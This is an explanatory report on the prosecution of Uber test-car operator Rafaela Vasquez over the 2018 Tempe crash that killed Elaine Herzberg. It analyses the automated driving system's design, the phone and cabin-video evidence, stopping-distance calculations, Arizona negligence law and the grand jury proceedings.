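# The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez for the 2018 Uber self-driving death in Tempe

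## The crash, the operator's job and the charge of negligent homicide

Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of an Uber self-driving test car that struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The Associated Press called Herzberg's death the first fatality involving a self-driving vehicle. An operator, also called a safety driver or backup driver, sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and the automated system, and had to take over when the system could not handle a situation. Vasquez was alone in the car. In 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment. Prosecutors never charged Uber. Because of the plea, no trial jury weighed the disputed facts, including whether Vasquez was watching a television show on her phone, as police concluded, or only listening to it, as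 her lawyers say.

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents to improve safety.

### The crash on Mill Avenue

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), which built and tested the company's self-driving cars, had added its own experimental automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that steered, braked and accelerated. The ADS worked only on routes that Uber ATG had mapped in advance. That evening's route was an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, and Uber ATG's cars had already driven it about 50,000 times.

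Vasquez had been on public roads for nearly 39 minutes and was finishing her second lap. The automated driving system had been driving continuously for about the last 19 minutes. Before that, it had signalled that it was disengaging. Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later, noted the event on a tablet and switched the system back on.

The car was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg, who was 49, was walking east from the median across the northbound lanes, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north, and signs on the median prohibited pedestrians from crossing. It was dark, but the street lights were on and the road was dry. At 9:58 p.m. the front of the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Vasquez was unhurt. The NTSB concluded that the car had slowed before the crash because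 the ADS planned to turn right at the next intersection, and found no sign that the system had slowed for Herzberg.

### What the automated driving system did

The ADS detected objects mainly with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted where it would go. It based the prediction on the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and on a goal that the software assigned according to the object's class. For example, an object classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.

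According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document to the investigation, when the software changed an object's class, it left the object's earlier positions out of its new prediction, in effect treating it as a new object. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. It therefore kept discarding the positions that would have shown a person walking steadily across the road.

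The design also did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and it could predict a crossing only from observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The sequence below comes from the car's data, as the NTSB reported it.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
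|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
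| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round no longer possible; one-second suppression of action begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg for about four seconds, but the software predicted that she would either stay still or move along the neighbouring lane, neither of which would have put her in front of the car.

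### Why the design relied on the operator to brake

Even when the software calculated, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, the ADS did not brake hard, because Uber ATG had limited how sharply it could do so. The design defined an emergency as any situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The Volvo could brake harder than 0.71 g; Tempe police calculated an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

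In an emergency, the ADS held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber ATG called action suppression. During that second the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took control. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber ATG told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which an experimental system detects a hazard that is not there and makes an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, accuse Uber of trading safety for a smoother ride.

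When the second ran out, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow gradually; it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Under the limits, braking that builds at 5 metres per second cubed needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, but the ADS registered the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. By the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

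The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever the ADS was on. Volvo and Uber ATG considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. An operator can do little with a warning that comes 0.2 seconds before impact, so the arrangement could work only if the operator had already seen the danger unaided.

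### The operator's job

Once the ADS was running, Uber ATG's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the system, and to take control to avoid a collision. The operator had to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and one foot above the brake so that they could take over quickly. They also had to report unusual events by "tagging" them on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. A tag might record a stopped school bus, an odd action by the ADS or a fault in the equipment, and took one or two taps while the car was moving.

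Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and making the notes. In September and October 2017, Uber ATG merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for a single operator and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez, who had joined in June, first trained for the passenger seat and began training as a sole operator on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

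Just after the crash, an Uber spokesman told the New York Times that the second person's role had been purely about data, a remark that Kratter and Morrison quote against the company. The NTSB agreed with the lawyers that the second person had a safety role. A second person could notice a hazard and was also a reminder to the driver of what the job was, while a lone operator had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet. On the night of the crash, the lack of a second observer probably mattered more than the added tablet work, since the tablet recorded no input from Vasquez after she switched the ADS back on 19 minutes before impact.

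Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, describe a task that is not among the four duties. They say Uber required operators to follow Slack messages from headquarters on a work phone and reprimanded those who did not respond promptly. But Uber ATG's written policy prohibited cell phone use, and using a phone while operating a car was grounds for dismissal. If both accounts are right, the ban had a large exception in practice for work messages.

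Kratter and Morrison say that Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times before, without incident and without encountering a jaywalker. The NTSB gives the same number of runs. But Vasquez and other operators told its investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and the training course had included motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Both accounts can be true only if she encountered all her jaywalkers on other routes. The discrepancy has some legal weight because the charge against her depended on a risk that she ought to have perceived.

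### Negligent homicide in Arizona law

The indictment charged Vasquez with one count of negligent homicide, as Dungan (2020) reported in *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death*. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification*, a person commits this class 4 felony by causing another person's death with criminal negligence. Herzberg's death was not disputed, so prosecutors had to prove that Vasquez caused it and that she was criminally negligent.

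Under the Arizona State Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, criminal negligence requires that a person failed to perceive a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", in this case the risk that someone would die. The failure must also be a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The prosecution does not have to show that the defendant knew of the danger. Someone who is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it is reckless, and Justia's *§ 13-1103* (2023) classifies recklessly causing a death as manslaughter.

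Much depends on who the reasonable person is. Kratter and Morrison complain that prosecutors let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with someone else whose job was to monitor a fully automated one. The words "in the situation" support the comparison they wanted, but it is less clear that it helps her. A person who monitors an automated car for hours may well lose focus more easily than a driver, but watching the road was also the main thing Uber ATG paid Vasquez to do.

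The Arizona State Legislature's *13-203. Causal relationship between conduct and result; relationship to mental culpability* requires that the death would not have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. Arizona's courts also require proximate cause, a close enough link between the conduct and the harm. Under the "but for" test, the conduct need not be the only cause. Herzberg might have lived if Vasquez had been looking at the road, and she might also have lived if Uber ATG had designed the braking differently. Faults in the car would therefore not have cleared Vasquez by themselves. Under the same section, harm that comes about in an unexpected way still counts if it is similar to the probable harm and the defendant should have known that the conduct made it substantially more probable. A prosecutor could have used that rule to answer the argument that no operator could have foreseen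 the software's particular failure.

### The grand jury and the two meanings of "probable cause"

A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a charge. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *21-413. Indictment upon probable cause*, it must indict if all the evidence together convinces it that there is probable cause to believe the person is guilty. This standard is much lower than the one at trial, where the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

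The proceedings are also one-sided. The State of Arizona's *Supplemental Brief* (2021), from a different case, explains that the defence cannot cross-examine the witnesses and that grand jurors may hear the suspect's evidence but have no duty to. But the prosecutor must present the case fairly and include any "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter the grand jury from finding probable cause. Vasquez's lawyers argued that prosecutors had broken this rule. The prosecutors replied that her version of events belonged at trial and that, before a grand jury, "the State is not required to disclose every alternative theory of events" (quoted in Kratter and Morrison, *Demand For Dismissal*, 2022). Her indictment therefore means that enough grand jurors found the charge well founded on the evidence prosecutors presented, not that they found her guilty.

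The NTSB uses "probable cause" to mean its explanation of why an accident happened, not the standard for an indictment. In this case it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The NTSB "does not assign fault or blame", and it did not apply a test of gross deviation or guilt. Kratter and Morrison make the same point in a footnote, where they call it a false equivalency to set the agency's finding beside the indictment standard. They are plainly right, because a driver can be the probable cause of a crash in the NTSB's sense without having committed a crime.

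### Chronology

- **September to October 2017:** Uber ATG goes from two operators per car to one.
- **18 March 2018:** The test car kills Elaine Herzberg.
- **March 2019:** Prosecutors decline to charge Uber as a corporation.
- **19 November 2019:** The NTSB adopts its final report.
- **27 August 2020:** A grand jury indicts Vasquez. She pleads not guilty on 15 September, the date given in the Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2020).
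- **2023:** Vasquez pleads guilty to endangerment.

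## The phone records, cabin video and crash reconstruction

### The Hulu records

Vasquez had two phones in the car, one personal and one for work. Tempe police seized both and extracted their contents under a search warrant. KTLA reported that police also requested data from Hulu, YouTube and Netflix, whose apps were on one or both phones.

Hulu's records show that Vasquez's account streamed the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes, until 9:59 p.m., according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). The NTSB examined the same records and put the start at 9:16. The show was therefore already playing when the car reached public roads, and it stopped about a minute after the crash.

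According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Vasquez told federal investigators that neither phone was in use until she called 911 after the crash, and that she had been monitoring the automated driving system's interface on the tablet. The tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes, though she may have been looking at it without touching it. Her statement about the phones was wrong, and her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, do not defend it. They say that her personal phone was playing the show over the car's Bluetooth and that she was only listening.

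The Hulu records cannot establish whether Vasquez was watching, because a stream leaves the same record whether or not anyone looks at the screen. Police relied on video of her face to show that she was.

### The cabin video

An inward-facing camera, part of a system Uber ATG had installed to monitor its fleet, filmed Vasquez throughout the drive but did not film the phone she was allegedly watching. The NTSB reported that, about 15 minutes before the drive, she took a phone from a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view.

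Police and federal investigators each measured how long Vasquez looked down and got similar results. Police studied the last 21 minutes and 48 seconds of the drive, which covered 11.8 miles, and counted 204 downward looks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash*. Her eyes were off the road for 6 minutes and 47 seconds of that time, Good Morning America reported, which is 31 percent, or about two seconds a look. The NTSB studied the whole trip on public roads and found that she looked towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving.

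Tempe detective Kasey Marsland gave the grand jury a lower count, testifying that Vasquez looked towards her right knee at least 166 times, according to a 2022 letter from Kratter and Morrison. The letter contains no explanation for the difference from 204. The difference matters little, because the total time Vasquez spent looking down is better evidence of inattention than the number of looks.

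Some looks were much longer than the two-second average. The longest lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. The NTSB counted 23 looks in the nearly three minutes before the crash, seven of them at least three seconds long.

The NTSB found that Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. Police thought she looked up later, half a second before impact. Kratter and Morrison accept the NTSB's timing and object that Marsland told the grand jury Vasquez had looked down for seven seconds. They add that Uber let operators look away for up to five seconds at a time to carry out their tasks. Her last look was roughly at that limit, but the 26.5-second look was about five times as long, and an allowance for brief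 tasks hardly covers looking away for a third of the drive.

Police also noted that her face sometimes appeared to "show a smirk or laugh" while she was looking down. She could have been reacting to a show she was watching, or to one she was listening to while looking at something else. The video is strong evidence of where she was looking, which her lawyers largely concede, but it doesn't show what was on the screen.

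### Which phone was by her knee

The defence tells the two phones apart by the colour of their cases. Vasquez's personal phone, an LG Stylo 3, had a bright gold case, and her work phone, an LG Stylo 2, had a black one. According to Kratter and Morrison, the police extraction found Hulu on the gold phone, while the only media app on the black phone was YouTube. They say the cabin video shows Vasquez putting the black phone by her right knee at the start of the shift and, after the crash, picking up the gold phone from what appears to be the front passenger seat. The call records confirm that she used that phone. Kratter and Morrison conclude that she was looking at her work phone to follow Uber's Slack messages while her personal phone played the show from the passenger seat.

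Anyone with the video and the extraction report could check most of this. According to the motion, Marsland himself noted that the phone Vasquez took out at the start had a black case. Her lawyers say prosecutors never addressed these details and replied only that she could raise them at trial.

The NTSB reached the opposite conclusion and named her personal phone as the distraction in its statement of probable cause. But its report's description of the video mentions only "a cell phone", with no model or colour, and the report does not explain how investigators identified the phone as her personal one. Kratter and Morrison say the agency relied on many of Marsland's findings about her distraction. The agency analysed her glances itself, so their criticism is stronger on which phone it was than on how long she looked at it.

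Marsland had also relied on timing, writing that she took out the phone at around the time the Hulu stream began. By the NTSB's times, she took it out at least ten minutes earlier. The agency also found that she repeatedly looked towards and interacted with something at the bottom of the console before the car reached public roads. She could have been starting a show on it or reading messages.

The main weakness in the defence account is that it also contradicts what Vasquez told investigators.

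| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, as reported by the NTSB | In her purse, not in use | On the passenger seat, not in use | The tablet |
| Conclusion of the NTSB | At the bottom of the console, streaming | No finding | The personal phone |
| Kratter and Morrison | On the passenger seat, playing audio | By her right knee | Slack on the work phone |

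Her lawyers gave different locations for both phones than she had, and said she looked down at Slack rather than the tablet. People can misremember details after a fatal crash, but at a trial prosecutors could have argued that the defence had fitted its account to the evidence.

The Slack part of the account has less evidence behind it than the part about the cases. The motion says in one place that Slack was on both phones and in another that it was only on the work phone. Kratter and Morrison also say they understand that the 2018 version of Cellebrite, the extraction tool, could not detect Slack messages. If so, the extraction cannot show whether she was using Slack. A log of the messages sent that evening might have shown whether there was anything to read in the last six seconds, but the motion cites none.

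The defence therefore has more specific published evidence than the prosecution about which phone was by her knee, but no record of what she was doing with it. If it was the work phone, she was still looking away from the road, but a jury might have judged her reason less harshly.

### Uber's rules on phones, audio and Slack

Uber ATG banned drivers from using hand-held devices, and from texting or dialling even when the car had stopped in traffic, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. But they could use a hands-free device mounted in the vehicle for official duties such as navigation.

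That exception might have covered reading Slack on a mounted phone. The NTSB found a slot just below the tablet that could hold a phone in good view of the driver, though the camera angle left it unclear whether Vasquez had used it. The exception would not have covered typing a reply. If Uber reprimanded operators who did not respond promptly, as her lawyers say, it was pushing them to break its own policy.

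Uber ATG reviewed its phone policy with Vasquez during her training in June 2017. She signed a general agreement to follow the driver rules, but the company had no record that she had signed or received the phone policy itself. According to the NTSB, the company identified 18 operators between April 2017 and February 2018 who had broken the policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

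Kratter and Morrison cite a document attached to their motion as evidence that operators could stream content as long as they did not watch the screen. In their letter they go further and say that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to stay alert. If the defence is right about Uber's rules, Vasquez did not break them merely by streaming Hulu. Arizona law also distinguishes watching from listening, as a statute quoted by the NTSB prohibits drivers from viewing a television image.

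### What an attentive driver could have seen

Within four days of the crash, after watching the videos from the car, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that it "would have been difficult to avoid this collision", whether a human or a computer was driving. She said that Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Three months later, police released a report that called the crash "entirely avoidable". Kratter and Morrison quote Moir's remark in Vasquez's defence.

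The forward-facing camera's footage made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably further than the footage showed. Five of the six street lights within about 600 feet were working, and the nearest was 47 feet from the point of impact.

According to Kratter and Morrison, Marsland told the grand jury that the nearest light was 20 to 30 feet away and that the area was "very, very well lit". They correctly point out, using the NTSB's measurements, that he understated the distance. But the NTSB still concluded that the lights were bright enough for an operator to see Herzberg crossing.

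Herzberg was not easy to see. She was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. According to the motion, the bicycle had no headlight. The NTSB saw a small one in the video, apparently switched on, but its beam pointed across the road and was barely visible.

Police tested visibility at the site at 10 p.m. on 22 March, after Moir had spoken. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path while another officer drove the Volvo towards the site at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet away.

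That distance greatly overstates how far away an ordinary driver would notice a pedestrian, because the officer was moving slowly and looking for one. Kratter and Morrison add that the stand-in was at least ten feet further into the road than Herzberg would have been when the Volvo was that far away, and that vegetation would have hidden her. Their objection does not apply to the final approach, because the NTSB found a clear line of sight from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

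According to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash 'Avoidable,' Driver's Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, police used 143 feet rather than 637 feet in their stopping calculation, to allow for an ordinary driver who was not expecting a pedestrian. They estimated that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg at that distance.

### Whether the car could have stopped

The distance needed to stop is the distance the car travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. For initial speed *v*, reaction time *t* and steady deceleration *a*, the total is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). Marsland used a speed of 43.5 mph, or 63.8 feet per second, and calculated a braking distance of 68.5 feet.

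With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the car travels 32 feet before it starts to brake and stops after about 100 feet, about 43 feet before reaching Herzberg. With a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, it travels 80 feet before braking and needs about 148 feet to stop, five more than the 143 feet available, so it reaches the point of impact at about 12 mph. The car can stop within 143 feet only if the reaction time is about 1.17 seconds or less.

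Marsland based his opinion on a half-second reaction time, which he had estimated from Vasquez's eye movements just before the crash. The published range he cited was 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. Her lawyers say he told the grand jury he had used the top of that range, and this became one of their main complaints about the hearing. They are also right that her own reaction time was the wrong measure, because the legal standard is based on a reasonable person. His estimate may have been too low. By the NTSB's timing, she looked up about one second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, which suggests a reaction time closer to one second.

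Kratter and Morrison say the car would have hit Herzberg in the 1.25-second case. But police considered the crash avoidable in that case too, because Herzberg was still walking. Braking would have delayed the car by 0.57 seconds, according to Phoenix New Times, enough time for her to walk another 2.64 feet, and she needed only 2.1 feet to get clear.

That leaves a margin of about six inches, which is weak support for calling the crash "entirely avoidable". Vasquez's lawyers also argue that Herzberg was walking faster than police assumed, at about 6 feet per second rather than 4.67. If so, Herzberg would have cleared the car by more than a foot, so the higher speed helps the prosecution.

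The NTSB reasoned that drivers do not usually look beyond their own lanes on a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away. Kratter and Morrison accuse Marsland of overstating the distance at which Herzberg was visible, and say that using 243 feet would have led to "a completely different conclusion". But 243 feet is 100 feet more than Marsland allowed in his stopping calculation, so using it would give the driver more time.

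| Distance at which the driver notices Herzberg | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 feet (police) | 0.5 seconds | 100 feet | Stops 43 feet short |
| 143 feet (police) | 1.25 seconds | 148 feet | Reaches the point of impact at about 12 mph |
| 243 feet (NTSB) | 1.25 seconds | 148 feet | Stops 95 feet short |
| 243 feet (NTSB) | 2.7 seconds | 243 feet | Only just stops |

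The NTSB gave a smaller margin than 2.7 seconds, saying that the driver had to apply maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section. Vasquez's lawyers put the margin at 1.8 seconds by subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the 3.9 seconds before impact. This understates the margin, because 3.9 seconds is the time to impact without hard braking, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Even so, 1.8 seconds is longer than the slowest reaction time in Marsland's range.

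The NTSB still said only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. One reason for caution is that a driver might not have noticed Herzberg as soon as she came within a normal field of view, at 243 feet. She was wearing dark clothing and was away from any crosswalk. A driver who did not recognise her until 143 feet, and then took 1.25 seconds to react, could not have stopped in time. The calculations also depend on the driver braking as hard as the car allows.

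Even if the car could not have stopped in time, Vasquez might still have caused Herzberg's death. Kratter and Morrison criticize the prosecution because the grand jury heard no evidence that a 12 mph collision would have been fatal, but this point also weakens their own argument about causation. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If she could have survived an impact at 12 mph, an attentive operator might have saved her life just by slowing the car.

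## From the decision not to charge Uber to the 2023 guilty plea

### Why prosecutors did not charge Uber

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors would normally have handled the case. KQED reported that they had a potential conflict of interest, so Yavapai County took it instead. In March 2019, a year after the crash, the office of Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk told the Maricopa County Attorney's Office that, after "a very thorough review", it had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

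Gizmodo Australia reported that Polk did not explain her reasoning and that charging a corporation with manslaughter would have raised new legal questions. Such a charge would have been unusual but possible. In 2020, the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire. Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, so she did not have the agency's conclusions about Uber's safety management. Her letter cleared only the company, but prosecutors never charged any of its managers either.

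Meyer (2019) reported that Polk called for further investigation of Vasquez, the operator, including an expert analysis of the collision video. The request was sensible because the footage made the road look darker than it was, so it did not reliably show what an operator could have seen. With Uber out of the case, Polk left the rest of the investigation to Maricopa County.

Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later argued that Uber had steered the police towards her. Tempe police did depend on the company to explain its new, proprietary technology. The lawyers also suspect that Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash to avoid a lawsuit that would have forced it to hand over documents. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and a private settlement does not prevent prosecutors from bringing charges.

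### The indictment

The grand jury indicted Vasquez on 27 August 2020, and prosecutors announced the charge on 15 September, the day she pleaded not guilty. Dungan reported that the court released her with an ankle monitor. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the court had set a trial for February 2021, but that trial never took place.

Maricopa County Attorney Allister Adel said in a statement that "distracted driving is an issue of great importance in our community", according to Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*. Prosecutors had also presented the case to the grand jury as one of distracted driving. Tempe detective Kasey Marsland testified that Vasquez had been watching a show on her phone and that the crash "should have been easily avoided".

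The hearing transcript is 50 pages long, and Kratter and Morrison say jurors' questions take up half of it. The jurors asked about the lighting, the crosswalk, Vasquez's alertness and whether police had spoken to Uber's engineers. Marsland said he had met only upper management. Vasquez's lawyers say the vote to indict was very close.

### The motion to remand

In July 2021, Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. In Arizona a defendant cannot overturn an indictment just by arguing that the evidence was weak, so they had to show that prosecutors had presented it unfairly. Their motion lists 16 complaints, including the disputes over the two phones and Marsland's reaction times.

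Several of the motion's complaints concern the NTSB's final report. The report had been public for nine months, and a spokeswoman for the prosecutors had said they were considering its findings, but according to the motion nobody told the grand jury that it existed. The jurors therefore did not hear the agency's criticism of Uber's safety management, or learn that Uber ATG had recently removed the second operator from its cars and that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

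The omission is hard to defend, given how many questions the jurors asked about the car and the company. But the report would also have hurt Vasquez, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Kratter and Morrison play this down by saying her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns", but the agency numbered its findings without ranking them, and the second is that the emergency services responded in good time.

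Kratter and Morrison also dispute Marsland's testimony that Volvo's emergency braking could not run alongside Uber's system, but both companies considered the two incompatible. Their objection to his calling the site a "high pedestrian area" is stronger. On a day in June 2018, the city counted 69 pedestrians there between noon and midnight, 63 of them after 6:45 p.m., but a nearby venue had sold 1,418 concert tickets for that evening. It had sold 113 for the night of the crash. Scaling the evening count down in proportion gives about five people. The estimate is rough because it treats everyone who walked past that evening as a concertgoer, but it suggests that Marsland exaggerated. His description mattered because it made a pedestrian in the road seem like a risk that Vasquez should have expected.

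### The Uber employee who called the police

Shortly after the crash, a technical program manager at Uber called Detective Hauboldt, who led the police investigation. The motion does not name the manager but summarises the recorded 48-minute call. The manager said he was calling because he feared that Vasquez would take a disproportionate share of the blame, and he warned Hauboldt not to rely on Uber to be forthcoming.

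According to the motion, the employee said that Uber had moved to a single operator without an approved safety assessment because it wanted to log test miles faster. Two years before the crash, he had emailed his superiors suggestions for keeping operators attentive, which they rejected. Other operators had fallen asleep in the cars. He also said that Bosch, which made the steering system, had required an alert for operators who took their hands off the wheel, and that Uber had built the alert and then removed it.

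He offered documents and gave Hauboldt the name of an academic expert on attention. Kratter and Morrison say that Hauboldt never requested the documents or contacted the expert, and that they found no police report of the call. They also say that Hauboldt agreed during the call that the operator was essentially a passenger with nothing to do.

The grand jury heard none of this. Most of the call concerned Uber's failings, which would not by themselves have cleared Vasquez, and the employee accepted that she might share some responsibility. But his account of inattention among other operators was directly relevant to whether hers was unusual. The call was also relevant to a juror's question about Uber's engineers, because the police had spoken at length to someone who understood the technology and distrusted the managers Marsland had relied on.

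### The instructions on causation

Kratter and Morrison found no sign in the transcript that prosecutors had given the jurors Arizona's statute on causation, and they argued that this omission alone justified a new hearing. They quoted an Arizona Supreme Court opinion in support, but in the quoted passage the court said only that repeating legal definitions "would seem to be a better practice". The instruction might not have helped Vasquez much, since a defendant's conduct can meet the "but for" test without being the only cause.

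Their complaint about how the prosecutor handled the law on pedestrians is stronger. When a juror asked about a driver's duty to avoid hitting people, he let Marsland, a police officer, answer. When a juror later asked about a pedestrian's responsibilities, he told the jurors to discuss it among themselves. They had to work out on their own that Arizona law requires anyone crossing outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. They could have guessed that Herzberg was at fault, because Marsland had told them that there was no crosswalk at the site and that signs directed pedestrians elsewhere.

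### Whether typical inattention can be a gross deviation

Vasquez's lawyers complain that the grand jury compared her with an ordinary driver. In support, they quote Marsland's testimony that he was mostly concerned with "what we expect of most people" and had not looked into the available technology, because most people do not have it. But they acknowledge in a footnote that he was talking about Volvo's safety features, so the remark is weak evidence that he ignored the effect of automation on Vasquez.

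Better evidence is that, according to the motion, nobody at the hearing mentioned automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention when monitoring an automated system that is usually reliable. One juror asked whether anything might have slowed Vasquez's reactions, and Marsland replied that there was "no indication that fatigue was really any issue". Kratter and Morrison accuse him of dodging the question. His answer was accurate, as the NTSB also ruled out fatigue, but it did not address complacency, which can occur without fatigue.

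The NTSB described Vasquez's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her lawyers concluded from this that "by definition" it could not be gross negligence. That doesn't follow, because typical behaviour can be unreasonable. Many people read text messages while driving, and a jury can still find that one of them was grossly negligent.

Evidence of how well people typically pay attention should still matter. If hardly anyone can watch an automated car for hours without losing focus, a reasonable person could not meet a standard of constant attention. A jury that knew this might have decided that Vasquez had fallen only a little short of what Uber could realistically expect from a lone operator, which would have been ordinary carelessness rather than negligent homicide.

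The argument is more persuasive as an explanation for a wandering mind than for phone use. Vasquez had taken the phone out and started the show before the car reached public roads, so the monotony of that evening's drive cannot explain either decision. Complacency built up over 73 earlier runs might explain why she thought it was safe. The phone violations that Uber ATG had already found among its operators suggest that her behaviour was not unique, but the company fired half of the operators it caught, so it evidently did not regard phone use as unavoidable.

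Vasquez's understanding of the car's braking also matters. The lawyers Kratter and Morrison say that after a series of minor accidents as cars left the garage, Uber told operators that Volvo's emergency braking was always on, but they cite no document or testimony for this. The emergency braking actually switched off whenever the automated driving system was on. An operator who thought it was still working as a second braking system would have had more reason to relax.

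They also weaken their case by explaining the same glances in two ways, saying that she looked down because Uber required her to read Slack messages and also that she was a victim of complacency. An operator who looks away to follow an instruction is not necessarily complacent. A jury could have accepted a mixture of the two explanations, but evidence for one would not have proved the other.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An operator with only the 0.2 seconds that the car's alert gave Vasquez probably could not. But the prosecution's case was that she should have been watching the road before the alert, when she would have had several seconds to respond.

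### The State's reply and the demand for dismissal

In their written reply, prosecutors called the defence's evidence about the phones an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez was free to present at trial. They were right that they did not have to give the grand jury every theory that might help her. But they did have to present clearly exculpatory evidence, and it is debatable whether the phone evidence was that strong. If the grand jurors had believed it, they would have rejected the claim that she was watching television, but they would still have had video of her looking away from the road for a third of the drive.

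The public record does not make clear how the court ruled on the motion. The indictment was still in force eleven months later, so the motion had not led to a new grand jury hearing for Vasquez by then.

On 13 June 2022, Kratter and Morrison wrote to Rachel Mitchell, by then the county attorney, and demanded that she dismiss the case with prejudice, which would have barred prosecutors from charging Vasquez again. A week earlier, Mitchell's office had sent one of its prosecutors a letter saying it intended to fire her for excessive charging and for failing to review evidence in other cases. Kratter and Morrison quoted that letter at length and asked Mitchell to apply the same standards to Vasquez's case.

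Their comparison depends on the claim that the prosecutors never checked which phone was by Vasquez's knee, but they concede in a footnote that they do not know how much of the cabin video the prosecutors watched. They could show, however, that the prosecutors had not answered them. Judge David Garbarino had pressed the prosecutors about the phones at a recent settlement conference, where a judge helps the two sides look for an agreement before trial. According to the letter, prosecutor Edward Paine replied only that it was the "defense's position" that Vasquez had not been watching Hulu.

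The letter did not end the case. The prosecution continued for another 13 months, until the two sides reached a plea agreement.

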